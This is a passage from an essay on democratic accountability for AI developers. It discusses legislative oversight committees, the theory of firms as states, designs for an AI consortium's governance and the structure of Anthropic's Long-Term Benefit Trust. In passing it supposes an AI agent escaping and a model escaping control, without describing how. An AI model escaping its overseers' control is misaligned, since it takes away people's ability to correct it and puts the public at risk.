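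The government controls much of this access. In the detainee inquiry, the prime minister refused to let the committee question several officers, so the committee ended the inquiry early. The prime minister also sees each report before publication and can remove passages for security reasons. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. In 2025 the chair complained that the committee had too few staff and that they worked for the Cabinet Office, a department the committee oversees.

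Committees get more detail from witnesses in closed hearings than in open ones, where witnesses may prepare apologies rather than explanations. But when a hearing is closed, outsiders have to trust the members' conclusions, and independent scientists cannot point out technical mistakes.

A committee can combine private and public questioning. House members met Huang in private and described his answers to reporters that evening, and senators questioned him in public two days later. A committee could hear in closed session how an AI agent escaped, then publish a transcript once the repair was finished. It would have little reason to hear about an exemption from a training delay in private, since knowing who voted for the exemption and why would not help an attacker.

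### Do legislators know enough?

Companies and their supporters often object that politicians don't understand the technology. They usually cite the April 2018 Senate hearing at which Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could stay in business if its users paid nothing, and Mark Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements.

The Grand Committee made a more serious mistake seven months later. Collins read out part of an email from the seized papers, in which an engineer had warned in 2014 that Russian internet addresses were pulling billions of pieces of data from Facebook every day. Allan called the information partial. Facebook then said its engineers had looked into the warning and found no sign of Russian activity. Somebody who knew the systems might have advised Collins to ask what had come of the warning before he read out the email.

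Witnesses can also be wrong. In the human rights committee's hearing, an AI ethics consultant said that most large models make things up as much as 60% of the time and do not improve. Error rates vary enormously between models and tasks, but a committee member without technical advice would have trouble knowing that.

But many of the best questions of 2026 were not technical. Members did not need to understand neural networks to ask when OpenAI knew about the breach, whom it told and why it used a public inbox. Members who questioned Huang and Teter separately needed patience and good notes. The objection is strongest where a committee has to judge whether a safeguard works or whether a company searched its own records thoroughly.

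Legislatures can hire their own experts to assess technical claims. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, with about 140 permanent staff towards the end. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that the chance of a near-perfect space-based defence against Soviet missiles was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office stood by it after outside experts reviewed it. Congress later closed the office to save roughly $20 million a year, a political decision that did not reflect a shortage of qualified people.

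A committee can also call in an outside expert for a hearing. In London in 2018, the Grand Committee heard from Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, who disputed what Allan had said about Facebook's privacy controls. METR's Painter had a somewhat similar role at Hawley's subcommittee, though METR works with the laboratories and needs their cooperation. The Australian committee asked for more money for the country's AI Safety Institute. That would help, but the institute belongs to the government, which a committee may also need to question, as the tabled emails show. It would therefore be safer for a parliament to employ a few specialists of its own.

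### A joint committee for an AI consortium

It is unclear whether anyone has published a proposal to put an AI consortium under a committee like the one for Europol or an assembly like NATO's. Australia's committee recommended a standing committee of a single parliament, which would have the same trouble with foreign witnesses as its predecessor.

| Question | Australia's AI committee | Europol scrutiny group | Intelligence and Security Committee |
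|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | The committee, from anyone in Australia | The group, from Europol, with exceptions | The committee, from the agencies, unless ministers refuse |
| Who can demand answers? | The committee, from anyone in Australia | The group, from Europol's director | The committee, from agency heads |
| What can they block or change? | Nothing directly; they propose laws | Nothing | Nothing |
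| Whom can they remove? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who chose them? | Parliament, from its elected members | The European and national parliaments | The prime minister and Parliament |

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project has nine founding countries. If each sent four legislators to an oversight committee, as national parliaments do for Europol, the committee would have a workable 36 members. The treaty could require the project's director to appear before it. For a private body such as the Standards Authority, the duty to appear would have to come from its charter or national laws, or a government could make it a condition of antitrust permission.

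The timing would have to differ from Europol's, because a group that meets every six months could miss a three-month delay entirely. The charter could require the consortium to notify the committee of any exemption within a day, and require the directors who voted for it to appear within a week, by video if necessary. The charity could send its questions to a member beforehand. None of this would stop C's training run. If the members thought the exemption reckless, they would have to raise this with their own parliaments or with a regulator that could act on it.

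## Where comparing a firm to a state breaks down

Many of the powers that outsiders hold over the bodies examined so far, such as summoning a leader, rejecting a budget or voting someone out, come from states. Giving outsiders those powers over an AI consortium makes sense only if a group of companies resembles a state in the ways that matter. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether firms resemble states, though mostly to decide whether workers should elect their managers.

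### The argument for governing firms like states

The political scientist Robert Dahl set out the standard argument for governing firms democratically in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). If an association has to make decisions that bind its members, and the members are about equally able to judge their own interests, they have a right to govern it democratically. Dahl thought this is why citizens should govern the state. A firm also makes binding decisions about hours, pay and who keeps a job, and its workers are the same people we trust to vote. By this argument, they should govern the firm too, and anyone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

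*Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy 2014) uses the comparison between firms and states to test two common objections to giving workers a say in running firms. One is that workers lack the expertise to run a firm, but most voters could not run a finance ministry either. The other is that only the suppliers of capital should have a say, but landowners once claimed that only they should vote.

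*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, 2016) rejects six objections to the comparison: that firms have different aims from states, that shareholders own the firm, that workers agreed to obey, that workers can leave, that workers lack expertise, and that firms are too fragile for democracy. The paper doesn't claim to settle whether workplaces should be democratic.

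In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defines government more broadly and proposes a more modest remedy. She argues that people live under a government wherever somebody can give them orders and punish them for disobeying. She calls it private when the people under it have no say and no right to an explanation. Her examples include poultry workers whose supervisors refused them toilet breaks. She thinks that making it easier to quit, publishing rules and guaranteeing rights can also protect people from a bad boss, so she does not insist on elections.

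### Outsiders take no orders from an AI company

These arguments don't transfer easily to the outside public. Dahl argues that people bound by a decision should have a vote on it. In the invented example, the hospital chain and the patients' charity have good reason to care about what the companies do, but neither takes orders from them. Outsiders would need a different argument, based on being affected by the decision.

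Giving workers votes would not necessarily help outsiders either. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If they elected the managers, many voters could lose a great deal of money from a long delay. Employees know about dangers before anybody else, and some act on that knowledge. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That is a reason to protect employees who speak out, but speaking out doesn't make them the public's representatives.

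### Exit, money, duties and sale

Critics most often object that a worker can resign, while most people cannot easily leave their country. The political theorist Robert Mayer pressed this objection against Dahl in 2001. Dahl's defenders reply that someone with a mortgage and only one large employer nearby cannot easily afford to resign, and that the next firm will probably have the same kind of boss. Towns also hold elections even though residents can move away, so being able to leave does not by itself remove the case for a vote.

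The usual objection to Dahl, that a firm is easier to leave than a state, is very strong when applied to members of an AI consortium but weak when applied to outsiders. A member company can usually resign by sending a letter. A patient whom a model harms has no membership to give up, and living far from the developer's offices doesn't protect her.

States also have borders, which roughly determine whom they govern. A firm's membership changes whenever it hires or dismisses someone. Cockburn and Preminger, in *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023), use a worker-owned company to argue that even a democratic firm has to decide whom to admit, a problem they compare to migration. An AI consortium would have no border or payroll to define its outside public.

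Parliaments gained much of their power by controlling taxes. Charles I ruled England without a parliament for eleven years, but had to summon one in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. A company raises money from investors who give it voluntarily and often ask for little control in return. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, NPR reports. The buyers of its ordinary shares hold at most 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. No outside investor could have forced the company to share power by refusing to buy, because plenty of others wanted the shares.

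Officials of a state are supposed to serve its public, while company directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose and the people the company's conduct affects. But under Delaware law those people cannot sue a director who ignores them. In a listed company, only shareholders who together hold 2% of the shares, or shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over how directors balanced these interests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* adds that public benefit corporations must report to shareholders on their public benefit only every two years, and can keep the report private.

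A firm that deliberates too long can lose to competitors and go bankrupt, which rarely happens to a state. Evidence from Germany weakens this objection to worker representation. Since 1976, large German companies have given workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, though a chair from the shareholders' side can break ties. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), studied a 1994 reform that ended the requirement for certain new companies to give workers a third of the seats. They found that companies with worker directors invested more, and they found no clear evidence that these companies were less profitable. Still, a manufacturer can usually spend three months discussing a new factory, while a frontier AI developer may think it is only three months ahead of its competitors.

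A firm's owners can also sell it or close it. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its people became citizens of one of two new states, each with a parliament. If A, B and C dissolved their consortium, no successor would owe the charity anything. The reporting rules, the records and any promise to consult outsiders could all quickly disappear unless the charter required somebody to keep them.

### A consortium as an alliance

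Even if Dahl's parallel holds for a single firm, it may not hold for a consortium, because the members, rather than the consortium itself, employ and govern the staff who train the models. A consortium is more like an alliance, whose members keep their own armies and can refuse to send them.

In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command but kept it in the alliance, and NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Belgium. The other members could complain but couldn't stop him. An AI developer could similarly reject any consortium rule on training while still attending the meetings, where it learns about its rivals' incidents.

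### A vote of no confidence, and what happens when a member leaves

On 28 March 1979 the House of Commons voted 311 to 310 for no confidence in James Callaghan's government. Callaghan called an election, lost it and left office in May. The tax collectors and the police kept working under the new government, and Callaghan's supporters still had to obey its laws.

Suppose the invented consortium now has an assembly of 30 outside representatives, who can dismiss the consortium's chair with 20 votes. The consortium costs $100 million a year, of which A pays $40 million, B $25 million and C $35 million. The representatives are angry that the chair let C start training during the delay.

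1. The assembly votes by 22 to 8 to dismiss the chair, and she leaves that day.
2. The assembly approves a successor who has promised to cancel C's exemption, and he cancels it.
3. C resigns from the consortium, stops paying and continues its training run.
4. A decides that it can't afford to be three months behind C. It resigns too.
5. B stays. The consortium now has a quarter of its budget and authority over one company, the one that had opposed the exemption all along.

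The assembly won every vote, but the charity is worse off because A is now training as well. Removing a leader changes what an organisation does only if the organisation still controls something after those who lost the vote have left.

A similar thing happened inside a single company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, using a power it clearly had. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Hundreds of employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which would have left the board with few staff. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how staff would react to a safety decision. It does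 show that a vote to remove a leader is worth little when the staff can go elsewhere.

The consortium's founders could make leaving harder. The charter could bind a departing member to the rules for six months after it resigns, which would outlast the delay. But if C ignored that obligation, the others would have to ask a court to enforce a promise not to train a model, and the court might find the promise illegal under antitrust law. Each member could also put down a large deposit, say $500 million, and forfeit it if it broke the rules while leaving. That would deter a small company, but a developer worth more than a trillion dollars might willingly forfeit the deposit for a three-month lead.

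The more reliable solution is for someone else to make membership valuable. If governments bought models only from members, or cloud companies rented large clusters only to them, C would lose more by resigning than by accepting the new chair, as ICANN's contractors would. For an AI consortium, that pressure would come from governments and large customers, so the assembly's power would depend on their support.

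Germany's rule for dismissing a chancellor is worth borrowing in any case. Its parliament can do so only by electing a successor in the same vote, as it did in 1982 when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. An assembly bound by the same rule could not leave a consortium without a chair during a security incident.

### Delegates from states and delegates from companies

A democratic government's delegate to a body like CERN gets her authority from voters, if only indirectly, whereas a company's delegate gets hers from a chief executive and a board that can answer to very few people.

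At Anthropic, seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share. Each has one vote on how to use it, so four who agree can carry most shareholder decisions. If they reach no majority, the share's votes normally follow the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A trust with five trustees elects most of Anthropic's board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a slim majority of the votes at Google's parent company. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, and no shareholder elects the foundation's board. If each company sent one delegate to the planned Standards Authority, the three delegates' authority would come from perhaps two dozen people.

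A minister in a democracy has to answer to the public in a way that a company's delegate does not. A British minister who agreed to a reckless exemption would have to explain it to voters, including patients, hospital staff, investors and union members, while a company's delegate would answer to managers who had probably asked for the exemption. Governments may still often send worse representatives than companies do. A dictatorship's delegate has no voters behind him, and a democracy's delegate can promote his own country's interests at everyone else's expense, so we shouldn't assume that a treaty body is democratic just because its members are states.

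Intelsat seated delegates from both governments and companies, but the governments had chosen the companies, so even a company's delegate owed her seat partly to a government.

### Who counts as affected

If outsiders deserve a say because decisions affect them, somebody has to decide who is affected. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a group cannot choose its own voters by voting, because it would first need to know who may vote. He thinks the best answer in principle is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects.

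Nobody knows who will be affected by a decision until it has been made. If the consortium keeps its delay, the main people affected are the hospitals, their patients and C's investors. If C trains its model and it works as intended, C's customers and rivals are affected. If the model escapes control, almost anyone might be. Giving the vote to those affected would therefore require knowing the outcome in advance, but the outcome depends on who votes.

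Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, including decisions that a group might have put on its agenda but didn't. On this view, nearly everybody in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. He accepts this in principle and then looks for substitutes. A group could limit itself to decisions that affect only its members, or compensate the outsiders it harms.

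Compensation would work quite well for some of the people in the invented example. The consortium could pay hospitals for the cost of a delay it imposed at short notice. Compensation would work badly for the charity, because a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its assets, and money does little for people who have died. Limiting the consortium's agenda is even less promising, because a body that could decide only matters that don't affect outsiders would have no reason to exist.

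Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision does not entitle someone to a vote on it, because some decisions belong to one person by right. When four men propose to the same woman, her choice matters a great deal to each of them, but none of them gets a vote on whom she marries. C could say the same about its own chips. That argument would be convincing for a decision such as the colour of its offices, but owning something has never included a right to expose other people to serious danger with it, which is why a chemical company needs permission to build a plant beside a school.

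Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. This avoids the absurd result that everyone votes equally on everything. But it requires a measure of stakes, which the parties disagree about. The hospitals would point to patients who are certain to wait, and the charity to a disaster that may never come but would affect far more people. If a consortium let its own staff measure the stakes, the staff would in effect decide the result.

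### Four ways to choose representatives

No method completely avoids Goodin's problem. The methods differ in who chooses the representatives and in what happens to those who do the job badly.

| Method | Who chooses | Who can remove a representative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open election | Anyone who registers | The same voters, at the next election | Organised groups can dominate a low turnout |
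| Seats for interest groups | The groups, or officials who pick them | Whoever chose them | Someone has to decide which groups qualify |
| Random selection | A lottery | Nobody, until the term ends | Members are new to the subject and soon leave |
| Second chamber | Depends on how its members are chosen | Depends on how its members are chosen | The two chambers may deadlock |

AI developers could influence an election of outside representatives, even though an election sounds like the most democratic option, because they have hundreds of millions of users and could remind each of them to vote. A company that wanted to end the delay to its next model could ask its users whether they would like the model sooner. ICANN's global electorate of about 34,000 suggests that few other people would vote.

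Seats for interest groups suit a body that makes decisions every week. A patients' charity can follow the subject for years, hire an expert and complain publicly if the board ignores it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs this ability to organise and challenge decisions, together with separated powers and independent sources of information. But somebody has to choose between the hospitals and the charity, or seat both and then deal with everybody else who asks for a place. When California reserved places on the body planning CalCompute, it gave that choice to legislative leaders, whom voters can at least remove.

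Selecting outside representatives by lot avoids having to decide who they should be. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 randomly selected members, who heard evidence on abortion over several weekends and recommended changing the law. Voters approved a constitutional amendment by referendum in May 2018. Among AI companies, Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies, and Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor doubt that such exercises give participants much power, because the company decides what to ask and whether to follow the advice. They add that seeking consensus can hide minority objections.

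Unlike the companies' panels, the Irish assembly advised a parliament that had asked for its advice, and a referendum followed. A consortium could copy some of this by having an independent body draw the panel's members and by promising in its charter to vote on whatever they recommend. Such a panel could sensibly decide in advance how much delay the public would accept for a safer model, but it would be poorly suited to day-to-day decisions such as C's request.

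*Firms as Political Entities* (Ferreras, 2017) offers the most ambitious design. A company would have two chambers, one for investors of capital and one for workers, and managers would need a majority in both. Ferreras takes the idea from political history, in which a chamber for commoners gained the right to block what the nobility wanted. Applying the design to a consortium would mean giving the workers' chamber to the people AI affects, which again raises the question of how to select them.

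The rule would still change the result in the invented example. Two of the three companies want C's exemption, so it passes the company chamber. If a second chamber rejects it by 18 to 12, the exemption fails and the delay stays in force. But if the delay itself had needed approval from both chambers, any disagreement between them would have left all three companies free to train.

Fleurbaey raises this danger of gridlock in *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* (2023). In an AI consortium, deadlock would allow whatever was already happening to continue. The founders could again make a delay easier to start than to end, this time by letting either chamber start a short one. Companies would worry about activists imposing one delay after another, so the charter would also have to limit how often the second chamber could act alone. Fleurbaey's other concern is harder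 to address. Once managers stop serving only shareholders, it becomes unclear what counts as managing well, and a manager who answers to two groups can always defend a decision one group dislikes by claiming it was meant to please the other.

Seats for interest groups, with members appointed by an outside authority, seem the best available choice for most purposes, perhaps with an occasional citizens' panel on questions of value. They would leave out many affected people, but a company board leaves out nearly all of them.

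### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to protect outsiders without giving them seats. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special share with the power to elect and remove directors. The trust is supposed to make sure the company weighs the public's interests alongside its shareholders'. Its importance grew on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. At the opening bell, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. If he changed his mind, the trustees would be among the few people who could object.

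Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker. Anthropic says existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the trust. CNA reported in October that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined the trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The trustees are distinguished and appear independent of Anthropic's investors, but no patients' group, union or legislature had any part in choosing them.

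According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Most reports say only that the trust appoints four directors. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most board seats, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the trust's nominee is appointed.

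Suppose Company C had the same structure, and its trustees wanted it to respect the three-month delay. They would have to persuade the board, because trustees in this structure have no authority over strategy or daily management and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If their three directors voted for the delay and the founders' three voted against it, the seventh would decide. Replacing their own three directors would not gain the trustees a vote. They might gain one by replacing the seventh, but they would need the consent of a committee that includes one of the founders.

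The trustees also have to hear about the decision in time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trustees' right to be warned before the company takes certain important actions. Those actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to warn them before starting a training run early.

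An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can take a careless trustee to court. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no particular beneficiaries. This avoids having to define the affected public, but it also means that no member of the public can sue as a beneficiary. The trustees answer mainly to one another, when they come up for reappointment.

In an extreme case, the trustees also answer to the people they are meant to restrain. Fortune (2026), describing a paper published before the offering, reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Under the rules that NPR described in November, dissolving it takes all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, so investors can no longer do it alone and any one founder can block it. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over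 whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could combine against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights".

| Question | The trustees | The outside public |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | They receive advance notice of some actions | Nobody, beyond what the law makes Anthropic publish |
| Who can demand answers? | They can press the directors they elect | Nobody |
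| What can they block or change? | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| Whom can they remove? | Three directors, and a fourth with consent | Nobody |
| Who chose them? | Founders at first, then other trustees | Not applicable |

A defender could say that the trust is meant to insulate its trustees, because trustees who had to please voters or investors might be too frightened of losing money to support a delay. Central banks work on a similar principle, but Bernanke's career shows the limits of that comparison. When he ran the Federal Reserve, a president had nominated him, the Senate had confirmed him, and he testified to Congress twice a year about what he had done. As a trustee he has similar independence but does not have to testify at such hearings.

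There is also little evidence of how the trustees would behave in a real conflict. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months, when they felt they were leading the field. The trust does not appear to have publicly overruled the founders, though outsiders might not know if it had done so privately. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the trust's rules were still undisclosed. The share offering revealed more, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has published the full trust agreement.

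In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general confirming that a safety committee of its foundation can halt the release of a model. An elected official can therefore ask whether OpenAI is keeping its word, while Anthropic's trust seems to have no such outside party. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's commercial board, so the people who can stop a release often have a duty to the business as well.

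Anthropic could make the trust more representative of outsiders without changing who controls the company. It could publish the trust agreement, let universities or patients' groups nominate two of the five trustees, and have the trustees explain their decisions to a legislative committee once a year. The nominating groups would not include most of the people Claude affects, but a charity would at least know whom to contact.
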